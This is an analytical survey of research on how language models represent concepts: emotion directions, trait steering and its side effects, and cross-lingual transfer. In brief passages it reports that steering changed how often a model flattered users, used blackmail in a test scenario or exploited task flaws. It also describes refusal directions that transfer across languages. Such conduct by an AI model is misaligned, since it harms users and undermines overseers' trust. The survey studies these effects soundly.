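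Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to learn the remaining concepts. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The share of moves that agreed with AlphaZero's rose for all four players, from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Each stage had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to a single puzzle. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, and the second set may have been easier. One player found the right move for a concept before the lesson but missed it afterwards. The players called some of the ideas new or "not natural".

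The players learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the study, that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying. They describe one roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board. A chess player would understand that description but could not use it to find the move.

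*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although it was trained without human games. A language model learns from human writing, so it is even more likely to share human concepts, at least those about conduct.

### Teaching a model new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect a wide gap between human and machine concepts in language models too. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. A researcher who finds something like sentiment in a model and labels it "sentiment" will tend to assume that it matches the human idea. A new word would remind the researcher that it may not. They also expect the gap to grow as machines surpass people, and reject the view that bigger models will end up with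 our concepts.

Their method adds a word to the model's vocabulary. Researchers collect answers that share a quality, put the new word in the request ("Give me a ___ answer"), and adjust only the word's embedding until the request produces such answers. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven qualities in Gemma 3 4B. On average, a new word moved the answers 92 percent of the way from the model's usual behavior to the training examples. The words for flattery and wrong answers moved them slightly past the examples.

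The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant. To check a description, they substituted it for the new word in the request and measured the effect. Descriptions several sentences long, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers, closed 83 percent of the gap on average. Gemma's first synonym closed only 25 percent.

Some synonyms worked for no obvious reason. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. That may be too strong, because they didn't ask any people for a lack answer, and some might also have answered briefly.

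Other synonyms seem to reflect the existing word whose embedding each new word started with, more than what the new word learned. The new word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The new word for answers that often use the word "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single". The synonyms for this second word also had almost no effect on the answers.

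Most of the seven qualities already have short English names, so the study mainly shows that a new word can represent a meaning. A separate experiment tested an exception, a word for answers that are more probable under a stronger Gemini model than Gemma's usual ones, which is a quality people have no intuition for. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead.

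### A narrow vocabulary or poor labels

The second role component in Qwen and Llama, which runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and amateurs, is the best candidate for a dimension of behavior that people have no trait word for. Two companies trained these models separately, and the axis is nearly the same in both, so it is unlikely to be noise. It isn't hard to understand, but people lack a word for it because they use trait words to describe other people, who are never swarms or hives. The axis might not have appeared if Lu's list had contained fewer collective beings.

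The axes that are hard to name may not be concepts. Component analysis requires each axis to be at right angles to the earlier ones, so a third component captures variation left over from the first two and can mix several qualities that each have a name. Wozniak's "sensory-ennui" factor is an example of the same difficulty in human data. Names can also be uninformative because the method that produced them is weak. For example, one of OpenAI's ten features is labeled "misc. fiction/narration", which doesn't explain why the feature makes a model malicious.

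Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long enough description in existing words might capture any concept, but argue that it would be too clumsy to use. The word "house" is practical because we don't have to define it each time. The results for Gemma support both points, since descriptions of several sentences worked nearly as well as the new words, while single synonyms did not. For behavior, we seem to lack short names more than ways to describe what a model is doing.

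The grandmaster study suggests a way to tell whether a component people can't name is meaningless or just lacks a word. Researchers can show people answers from the two ends of the component, without a label, and ask them to sort new answers. If people sort well but can't agree on a name, they can perceive the component but have no word for it. If they sort no better than chance, researchers can steer the model along the component to test whether its behavior still changes in a consistent way. If it doesn't, the component doesn't need a name.

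## Emotion directions, and agreement across languages

Psychologists have rated emotion words for decades, so directions for emotions are easier to check than unnamed components. The ratings usually have two main dimensions, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, with joy at one end and grief at the other. Arousal is how intense or activated it is, so rage and excitement are high while boredom and serenity are low. These dimensions are close to evaluation and activity in Osgood's scheme.

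### How Anthropic found directions for 171 emotions

The main study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each emotion, they asked for 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total. Then they ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations about two thirds of the way through the layers.

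The direction for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all the emotions. The fear direction therefore contrasts fear with emotions in general, not with an opposite such as courage. The averages start at the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. The researchers also ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main components of those activations, and removed them from every direction. This makes the directions less likely to track ordinary features of text.

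In a component analysis of the 171 directions, the first component runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second separates serene and reflective emotions from angry and playful ones. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings from a 1977 study, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. The main axes match more clearly here than in any of the trait studies, because those mostly compared lists of words. But the two components account for only about 41 percent of the variation among the directions. Some of the rest presumably separates emotions such as fear and anger, which are both unpleasant and intense.

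Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the geometry and expected that word embeddings might show something similar. Plisiecki's GloVe directions for valence and arousal suggest that they were right. More importantly, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model's emotion directions affect its behavior. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed the description of an activity made it more likely to choose that activity over others. "Hostile" had the opposite effect. Steering also changed how often the model flattered users, used blackmail in a test scenario, or exploited flaws in a task instead of doing it properly.

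An emotion direction differs from a trait direction, even if both have the same name. Readings at the end of a user's message mostly reflected the user's emotion, while readings just before the reply predicted its emotional tone (correlation of 0.87). The researchers looked for a signal that stays on throughout a conversation, as a mood would, but found no convincing one. Someone who calls a chatbot calm usually means it tends to be calm, which a momentary reading can't establish.

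### Replications with other models and other stories

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure with the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no assistant training. On the same 45 emotions, the correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. With so few emotions the estimates are rough, and the 95 percent ranges (0.54 to 0.85 and 0.48 to 0.80) include Anthropic's figures. Evidently, a model doesn't need assistant training to arrange emotions this way.

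Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell generated a new set with the same prompts and the same writer, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This makes the two results easier to compare, but also less independent than they look. If Claude gives most of its frightened characters a racing heart, then "afraid" and "scared" will be close together in any model that represents racing hearts. Hollowell acknowledges this and describes the result as Gemma's representation of emotion as Claude writes it.

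As a rough baseline for how much the wording contributes, Hollowell averaged the embeddings of the words in each story, without running the rest of the model. The first component of these averages correlated with valence at 0.48, while the second correlated with arousal at only 0.18. So a fair part of the valence result comes from which words Claude uses in happy and unhappy stories, but the arousal result depends on how the model's layers process those words.

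In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) varied which model wrote the stories. They had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, then used each set to extract emotion directions from both models. The table lists the correlations beside those from the two studies that used Claude's stories.

| Study | Model | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
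|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

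The valence correlation hardly depends on whether Gemma or Apertus wrote the stories, but in both models the arousal correlation was at least about twice as high with Gemma's. The correlations in the last four rows are slightly inflated because they come from the best of 30 or 40 layers, whereas Hollowell fixed the layer in advance. The choice of layer matters a great deal in Gemma-4-E4B, where the valence correlation was near its peak at layer 16 and close to zero at layer 18 for one set of stories.

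In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three models that process both pictures and text. They extracted directions for six emotions from stories written by Gemini and Qwen models, photographs of faces, and computer-generated pictures. Agreement with human valence was again steadier than agreement with arousal. With only six emotions, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to reach the usual threshold of significance, so any single comparison is weak evidence.

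The source material affected the relations among the six emotions more than the model did. Median agreement was 0.95 between models using the same source, but 0.66 between sources used with the same model. One collection of photographs placed disgust closer to happiness in all three models. Any psychological structure inferred from a set of directions therefore partly reflects the material used to produce them.

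### Why arousal is the weaker axis

Stories are one reason arousal is weaker, but it is also weaker in a study that used texts written by people. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, computed directions for 27 emotions from a large collection of labelled comments. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single component correlated with the model's own valence ratings of the emotion words at up to 0.89, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for its arousal ratings. A weighted sum of several components reached 0.87 for arousal, but with only 27 emotions to fit, such a sum can correlate well partly by chance.

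As a harder test, the researchers then placed 44,728 English words on their two axes and compared the positions with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the axes accounted for about half of the variance in the valence ratings and 5 percent in the arousal ratings.

Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which an isolated word doesn't describe. "Party" is pleasant in nearly any context, but a party can be quiet or wild. This fits Hollowell's baseline, where arousal was almost absent from the embeddings and appeared only in later layers, after the model had combined the words.

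A second reason is that components of nearly equal size are unstable, and in Gemma 2 the second component accounted for 13.4 percent of the variation and the third for 11.6 percent. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, the number in Sun's study, arousal moved off the second component in two sets out of three, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. In the earlier layers, the sign of the correlation changed from layer to layer. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated, although the original correlation of 0.67 is slightly higher than Anthropic's. A weighted sum of components still recovered arousal at 0.89, so the information is present, but arousal doesn't reliably have its own component.

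Inconsistent human ratings may also explain some of the weak results for arousal. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) computed valence and arousal directions in a small multilingual model that represents whole sentences. The directions correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.36 for arousal on sentences from letters, blogs and newspapers, and at 0.70 and 0.65 on Facebook posts. The raters had agreed poorly about arousal in the first set of texts (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement) and well in the second (0.82), so their disagreement explains some of the low arousal correlation. It can't explain all of it, because the raters also agreed poorly about valence in the first set (0.34), and the valence direction still did well there.

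Cultures also differ more over arousal than valence, as the comparison of English and Japanese speakers showed. A model could therefore match one population's arousal ratings perfectly and another's badly.

### Emotion words in more than one language

Nearly everything so far is in English. Hollowell points out that the 1977 ratings came from 300 people in a single population. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, compared models with both English and Chinese speakers. For each of 26 emotions, they collected up to ten words that people associate with it in each language, and took the sparse autoencoder features that those words activate in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The English and Chinese feature sets partly overlapped.

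They then used the features to predict how people had rated 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features in both sets predicted the ratings about as well as all the model's features together, and much better than features in neither. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. A formula fitted to one language also worked on the other, but less accurately.

This is good evidence that the models use some of the same features for pleasant and unpleasant words in both languages. But the sets are broad. In Gemma, each contained around 8,000 of roughly 16,000 features, so many of them probably have little to do with emotion. The drop in accuracy between languages could mean that the model represents Chinese words differently, or that Chinese raters feel differently about the things the words name. The title's claim that AI "shares emotion with humans" goes well beyond a finding about which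 words people rate as pleasant.

Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026), in *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, looked for differences as well as similarities between languages. They took 200 emotion terms in each of English, Spanish, French and Mandarin from posts in which people described how they felt, and used an algorithm to group all 800 by the similarity of their activations. At first the groups mostly followed language. In the middle layers of three models, only 13 to 27 percent of translation pairs fell into the same group. After the researchers removed the similarity due to words being in the same language, this rose to 61 to 81 percent, compared with 16 to 21 percent expected by chance.

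The models also reproduced some known differences between languages. Earlier research had found that "frustration" is close to anger in English but closer to sadness in Spanish and French. In all three models, "angry" was among the five nearest English neighbors of "frustrated", while the Spanish *frustrado* was nearer to words for discouraged, distressed and desperate. The French evidence is weaker than Ries and colleagues suggest, because *frustré* had "furious" among its neighbors in all three models and "depressed" in only two.

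### Directions taken from one language and used in another

An engineer may want to extract a direction from English text and use it when a chatbot responds in Swahili. Studies of emotion differ on whether this is likely to work. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports similar emotion geometry across languages in Llama 3.1. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) found cosines between valence directions of only 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and 0.16 for English and French. It used only nine emotion stories, so noise may account for some of the difference.

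*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found highly similar directions for five languages, and a direction from one language worked in another. But these directions represent the task of labelling emotions rather than particular emotions such as joy or anger. A model can perform the same task in two languages and still divide emotions differently in each.

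The most thorough test concerns the Assistant Axis, which separates a model's usual manner from the roles it can play. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted this axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. It was generally lower for languages with less text on the web.

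Noise explains little of this. Two separate extractions agreed at 0.97 in English and at 0.89 in Swahili. If the two languages had the same true direction, measurements that reliable should agree at about

√(0.97 × 0.89) ≈ 0.93

The actual figure of 0.38 is far below that. Poor translations could still explain part of the gap, because a language model translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them. Chinese is an exception to the pattern. It has plenty of text, and Qwen's developer is Chinese, but its cosine with English was only 0.62. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's Chinese assistant may be defined partly by following rules, not only by being helpful.

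Moving an activation along the English axis also moves it 0.91 times as far along the Spanish axis, but only 0.38 times as far along the Swahili axis. This may be why transfer between languages tends to be uneven. Yoo and colleagues cite work by Kim and Kang in which directions for an "evil" persona transferred better from languages with a lot of text to languages with little text than the other way round.

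Refusal directions also transfer unevenly across languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a direction from any one of several languages with effective safety training also controls refusal in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) confirms this for English and Belarusian, but finds that directions from Bashkir and Tajik have no reliable effect in any language.

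*Personality Vector* (2025) used a different technique to study personality. It trained models on English dialogue that shows a trait, then added the resulting weight changes to Korean and Chinese models, whose personality scores moved in the intended direction. This suggests that the changes represent more than English vocabulary, but it doesn't show that Korean readers would recognize the trait.

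### A shared direction is not a shared judgement

A model can use the same emotion direction for every language and still fail to match the ratings of the people who speak them. Ries and colleagues cite research in which Western speakers usually viewed pride more positively than Asian speakers did. Suppose a model has a single valence direction and places the Chinese word for pride exactly where it places the English one. The model would score perfectly on a test of agreement across languages, but its reading of the Chinese word would reflect American feelings about pride. Another model might have a separate valence direction for each language, with a cosine of 0.4 between them, and each might closely match its own speakers' ratings. The second model would be less convenient for an engineer but would represent its users better.

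The models' representations of emotion in French and Spanish words may partly follow English standards. Ries and colleagues trained probes to read valence from the models' activations for these words, and the probes recovered English speakers' ratings of the translations more easily than the ratings of the original words. However, the French ratings did not come from native speakers, and the English scores were averages over several translations, which makes them less noisy and easier to predict. For Mandarin words, the English ratings were little or no easier to recover, and in Qwen they were generally harder.

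Tests of this kind need ratings from native speakers, which exist for emotion words in many languages. The transfer studies for refusal, personality and the Assistant Axis have no such ratings, so they can show only that a direction carries over between languages within a model. Raters in Delhi or Nairobi would be needed to test whether a warmth direction matches what people there mean by warmth.

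## What else changes when a trait is steered

Steering can test whether the trait people call warmth matches a dimension a chatbot has learned. An engineer who steers the chatbot toward warmth has to measure both how much its warmth changes and how much its other behavior changes. The second measurement is harder because she has to decide in advance which other behaviors to include.

### Directions that read traits better than they steer

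In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells computed Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B that were nearly perpendicular to one another. When a prompt described the model with a trait adjective, the directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high end of each trait from those for the low end, although the researchers had not fitted the directions to adjectives.

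To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten statements and asked it to pick the five that fit it best. Half described an outgoing person, such as "I make friends easily", and half a reserved one, such as "I don't talk a lot". Steering along the extraversion direction moved the model's choices from reserved to outgoing statements, in jumps rather than smoothly. But when the prompt also described an outgoing character, the model kept choosing outgoing statements however strongly they steered. They saw very little change in open-ended answers, though they read these without scoring them. All ten statements were about extraversion, so the test can't show whether other traits changed.

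The steering may have been weak because a model's self-descriptions and its actions depend on different directions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the directions that change a model's self-reports are geometrically separate from those that change its choices. Frising and Balcells derived their directions from questionnaire scores, so these might mainly change questionnaire answers.

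Steering can have a stronger effect on open-ended text, but it can also make answers less relevant. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors. For personality traits, a judge model scored the steered answers 90.8 out of 100 for showing the trait, slightly above the 87.9 for ordinary prompting. Across all 50 behaviors, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for prompting. Those averages probably include some steering strengths that were much too high, but they show that a reply can score well on a trait without addressing the question.

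*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports the same trade-off in two Gemma 2 models. Averaged over eleven measures, side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, and no method of steering activations was clearly better than asking for the behavior in the prompt.

### Forcing the directions apart

Engineers can subtract the shared part of two overlapping trait directions. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) tried this with the Big Five in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. Their directions for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.682, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism had a cosine of −0.554. Making the directions strictly perpendicular reduced the overlap but made steering much less effective.

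Geometry explains part of the loss. Removing the openness component from the extraversion direction leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is √(1 − 0.682²) ≈ 0.73. A steering vector of the same size then moves the activation only 73 percent as far along the original direction, and removing the overlap with three more traits can reduce this further. The removed component may also have produced much of the steering effect, if sociable and curious replies share a lively style.

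The side effects don't necessarily disappear either. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) applied milder and stricter versions of this correction to two models with about eight billion parameters each. They could not control the traits independently, even when the directions were perpendicular.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports more success with a different method, in which the directions are trained one after another so that each accounts for how the earlier ones have shifted the activations. The resulting directions are nearly perpendicular, and the paper reports independent control of several Big Five traits at once. Correcting for these shifts during training may therefore work better than trimming the directions afterwards, though the method still needs testing on larger models.

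A correction cannot supply a combination of traits that the examples lack. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to separate warmth from sycophancy. The researchers designed each training example to show only one of the two, but some evidently showed both. After the correction, the part of the map for warm replies without sycophancy was still almost empty. An engineer who wants a chatbot to be warm and candid would do better to start with examples of warm disagreement.

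### Nervousness in a small model, agency in a larger one

The most encouraging evidence that traits can be steered separately comes from *PERSONA*, which studied Qwen 2.5-7B. Steering toward nervous at a strength of 2 raised the model's nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100, while its carelessness score rose only from 2.8 to 18.2. The directions for the two traits have a cosine of 0.601, which might have suggested a larger rise in carelessness.

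This side effect is much smaller than expected from the cosine. Steering along the careless direction at a strength of 1 raised carelessness by 81 points. If the two directions are about equally long, steering toward nervous at a strength of 2 moves the activation 1.2 times as far along the careless direction, but it raised carelessness by less than a fifth as much.

Another pair of traits interfered even less. The researchers held steering toward "outgoing" constant and varied steering toward "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1.

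These tests each looked at only one other trait, so they could have missed other changes. A separate test in the same paper found changes in safety that a user would not expect from the traits' names. The unsteered model gave unsafe answers to 25.3 percent of a set of harmful requests. Steering it toward inventive raised this to 29.8 percent, and steering it toward nervous lowered it to 21.1 percent.

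*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) found much less separation. Yap gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model 50 tasks and tools for running code, searching the web, reading and writing files, and asking the user for help. Without steering, the model used 78 percent of its tool calls to ask for help. Yap then steered it along directions for five traits and measured the changes in standard deviations.

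| Direction | Autonomy | Tool use | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

All five directions made the model less likely to ask the user, including the one for deference, which should have made it more likely to ask. The directions were almost perpendicular, and the largest cosine between any two was 0.086. Yap concludes that they all act mainly on a single axis of agency, from deferring to the user to acting independently.

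The measures make this axis look stronger than it is. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user, even if it used no tools at all. Deference was scored as the reverse, so the two scores could not vary independently. At higher strengths, the directions for persistence and risk calibration mostly stopped the model from asking without getting it to do anything else. Their scores of 1.29, the highest in the table, therefore seem to reflect inaction more than initiative.

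The other three directions did increase the use of other tools, which is better evidence for a shared axis. The mix of tools still varied with the direction. With the autonomy direction, 48 percent of the model's tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use direction, 88 percent were web searches.

Yap's directions were nearly perpendicular, but they came from four different layers, and a cosine between directions at different layers is hard to interpret. Only the directions for tool use and risk calibration came from the same layer, and their cosine was −0.065. Probes for these two traits were equally accurate, but only steering with the tool-use direction changed what the model did rather than just making it act less.

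### Why right angles are not enough

*PERSONA* and Yap report opposite results. Overlapping directions had fairly separate effects in one model, and nearly perpendicular directions had overlapping effects in the other. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the models, tasks and measures all differed. Both results are possible because steering adds a direction at one layer, and many more layers process the change before it affects the reply.

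Later layers can make perpendicular steering directions similar. Suppose steering toward autonomy adds (1, 0) to an activation, steering toward tool use adds (0, 1), and the later layers turn every (x, y) into (x + y, 0.2x − 0.2y). In the result, the first number determines whether the model acts or asks, and the second determines which tool it tends to use. The autonomy direction becomes (1, 0.2) and the tool-use direction becomes (1, −0.2), so the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.92. Both make the model act more, and they differ only a little in their effect on tool choice. Later layers can also make two directions less similar, which might be what happened with nervous and careless.

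Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested how well geometry predicts side effects. They listed 67 behaviors, from concision to refusal, and found directions that reliably changed about 50 of them in each of three small Gemma and Qwen models. They steered along each direction at five strengths on prompts that included coding questions, angry complaints and borderline requests. A judge model then scored each of the roughly 128,000 answers per model from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

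Steering one behavior changed between 22 and 33 others on average. Significant changes were typically modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. The cosine between two directions explained at most 19 percent of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several other similarity measures explained 23 percent.

No similarity measure could have predicted these effects very well, because the effects often depend on which of the two behaviors is steered. In the smallest Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it must predict the wrong sign for one of the two effects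 in each of these pairs.

Ong and colleagues therefore used two different vectors for each pair of behaviors. One is the direction v that steers behavior i, and the other is a probe r that reads behavior j at a later layer. They predict the side effect as

effect of i on j ∝ (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where W is a table of numbers, fitted on ordinary unsteered text, that estimates how a change at the earlier layer will look at the later one. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Its rankings of which behaviors would change were less impressive, correlating with the measured ones at only 0.27 to 0.39.

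This seems to conflict with the embedding experiment on "winter", where side effects grew with the cosine. But in that experiment the model only had to choose between two words. Behavior in a long reply depends on much more of the model's computation, so the simple geometry probably affects it less.

### One word for several directions

In Yap's study, several trait names produced much the same behavior. Conversely, one everyday word can cover behaviors that a model can show separately. Someone who calls a chatbot sycophantic may mean that it agrees with false statements or that it praises the user excessively.

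*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports steering experiments on three models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers computed separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, meaning agreement with a user who is right. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior without affecting the other two, and steering along the praise direction changed only sycophantic praise. The results held in all three models and at two steering strengths.

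This is the clearest match under intervention among these studies, but the behaviors that match are narrower than what people call "sycophancy". That may also explain why Mahadik and Skapars found that probes for sycophancy transferred poorly between two groups of datasets. An engineer who steers along a single "sycophancy" direction can't be sure which of these behaviors she is changing. With separate directions, she could reduce false agreement without affecting compliments.

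Adding the directions for two traits, such as inventiveness and logic, may not fully capture their combination. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* tests this by extracting a direction from characters who scored high on two qualities at once, then checking how much of it the two single directions can reproduce. In Llama 3.1 8B, the part they could not reproduce averaged 0.38 of the joint direction's length, compared with 0.77 for the directions of two unrelated qualities.

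Adding directions is therefore a reasonable but incomplete approximation. Being both warm and honest may involve habits, such as breaking bad news gently, that belong to neither trait alone. The researchers did not steer with the sum and compare the results, so it is unclear whether the part the sum misses affects behavior.

### People do not keep dimensions apart either

People, too, sometimes let one property affect their judgment of another. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used 46 roughly spherical things, some plants and some man-made. People saw three at a time and chose which of two was more like the third, either in size or in kind. The researchers then gave the same task to two Gemma 2 models, which they steered toward size or kind with prompts or by changing the models' activations.

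With some methods, mostly prompts, the models were as accurate as people. The researchers then turned each set of judgements into a two-dimensional map and measured how much variance the model's map shared with the human one after rotation. No method matched the human maps well, particularly for size. With an ordinary prompt that named neither kind nor size, the shared variance was 0.50 for kind and only 0.02 for size.

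Studdiford and colleagues suggest that people comparing the sizes of two things are still influenced by an irrelevant property, such as whether both are fruit, while a well-prompted model can ignore it. If so, a model that separates size from kind perfectly is better than people at comparing sizes, but it imitates their judgments less accurately.

The maps themselves may also explain part of the low match. If a model judges only by size, its answers give information about only one dimension, and the second dimension of its map is mostly arbitrary. The study also concerns objects rather than behavior. Still, it shows that a model can be accurate on a named dimension and match the human map poorly, so an engineer has to decide which of the two she wants.

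### Are the side effects faithful?

A defender of trait directions could argue that many off-target effects are not errors. Nervous people may really be more careless, and a model that has learned this should become more careless when an engineer steers it toward nervousness. *PERSONA* takes a similar view of the overlaps between its directions. For example, it attributes the cosine of 0.751 between calm and dependable to a common stereotype in the training text.

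Some overlaps between traits in models match how traits group in people. Bhandari and colleagues found that extraversion overlaps with openness, and agreeableness with emotional stability. The Mongolian survey grouped the Big Five in the same way. Other overlaps are harder to attribute to human trait structure. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for outgoing and careless have a cosine of 0.635, but "lively" and "diligent" belonged to separate factors in the nine-language study, which gives little reason to expect such a strong link.

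The results from Ong and colleagues are a bigger problem for this defense. Correlations are symmetric, so if thorough people tend to admit uncertainty, people who admit uncertainty tend to be thorough. When steering toward one behavior raises a second, but steering toward the second lowers the first, at least one of the two effects contradicts the human correlation, whatever that correlation is.

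The side effects were also concentrated in one pattern, roughly elaborate versus terse answers, which accounted for about 64 percent of the variance in the effects of steering. In the same models' unsteered answers, the largest pattern accounted for no more than 10 percent. Noise probably explains part of the gap, since the steering effects are averages over many prompts, while the unsteered scores come from single answers. But if steering only reproduced the usual relations between behaviors, so many different kinds of steering would be unlikely to make answers wordier.

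A comparison with human correlations could settle the matter for any list of traits. People would answer the same prompts as the model, and other people would rate the replies. Different raters should score different traits, so that nobody infers carelessness from nervousness. If the side effects are faithful, steering trait i should change trait j by

Δⱼ / sⱼ = rᵢⱼ · Δᵢ / sᵢ

where Δ is the change in a trait's average rating, s is the trait's standard deviation across people's replies, and r is the correlation between the two traits in those replies. If nervousness and carelessness correlate at 0.3, for example, raising nervousness by two standard deviations should raise carelessness by 0.6. A much larger change, or one with the wrong sign, would be a distortion introduced by steering.

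Nobody can do this calculation yet for *PERSONA*'s 83.8 and 15.4 points, because the paper reports no human correlation between the two traits. The same people should also rate the steered replies. In *PERSONA*, the judge model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts, but in Ong's study human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of fifteen behaviors.

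Even a perfect fit would not show what happens when one person changes, because the correlations come from comparing different people. Lack of sleep may make people both nervous and careless, for example, in which case making someone nervous need not make them careless. Asking writers to make a neutral reply warmer would be a closer human equivalent of steering. If their warmer versions also agree more with the user's mistakes, a model that does the same is reproducing a human pattern. If the writers can add warmth and still correct the mistakes, the side effect comes from the model or from the way the engineer steered it.

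## Whether trait words and settings produce what users expect

Most people who want a warmer chatbot ask for a warmer reply or choose a friendly personality in the settings, and they assume the word will change the text as they intend. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) tested this assumption for words such as "enthusiastic" and "witty" in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*.

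### What "enthusiastic" does to a model's output

A model may define "enthusiastic" correctly and still write something unexpected when the word is in the prompt. Jones and colleagues therefore ignored definitions and represented each word by its effect on the output. Suppose a model has written an article in response to "write an enthusiastic article about cats". The researchers take the plain request, "write an article about cats", and calculate how to change the embedding of one of its tokens so that the model becomes more likely to write the enthusiastic article. The answer is a gradient:

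e(w) = ∇ log p(o_w | x)

Here x is the plain request, o_w is the text the model wrote when the request included the word w, and p is the probability of that text after the plain request. Each entry in the gradient measures how fast the log-probability changes as one number in the token's embedding increases. In the experiments, the model produced the texts by editing answers to 100 ethical questions to be more enthusiastic, more witty and so on, and the researchers averaged the 100 gradients for each word.

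Two words have similar effects if their gradients point the same way. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers counted word pairs as similar if the cosine between their gradients was at least 0.98 and dissimilar if it was below −0.5, and ignored everything in between. This produced a kind of thesaurus based on how words affect the model's writing.

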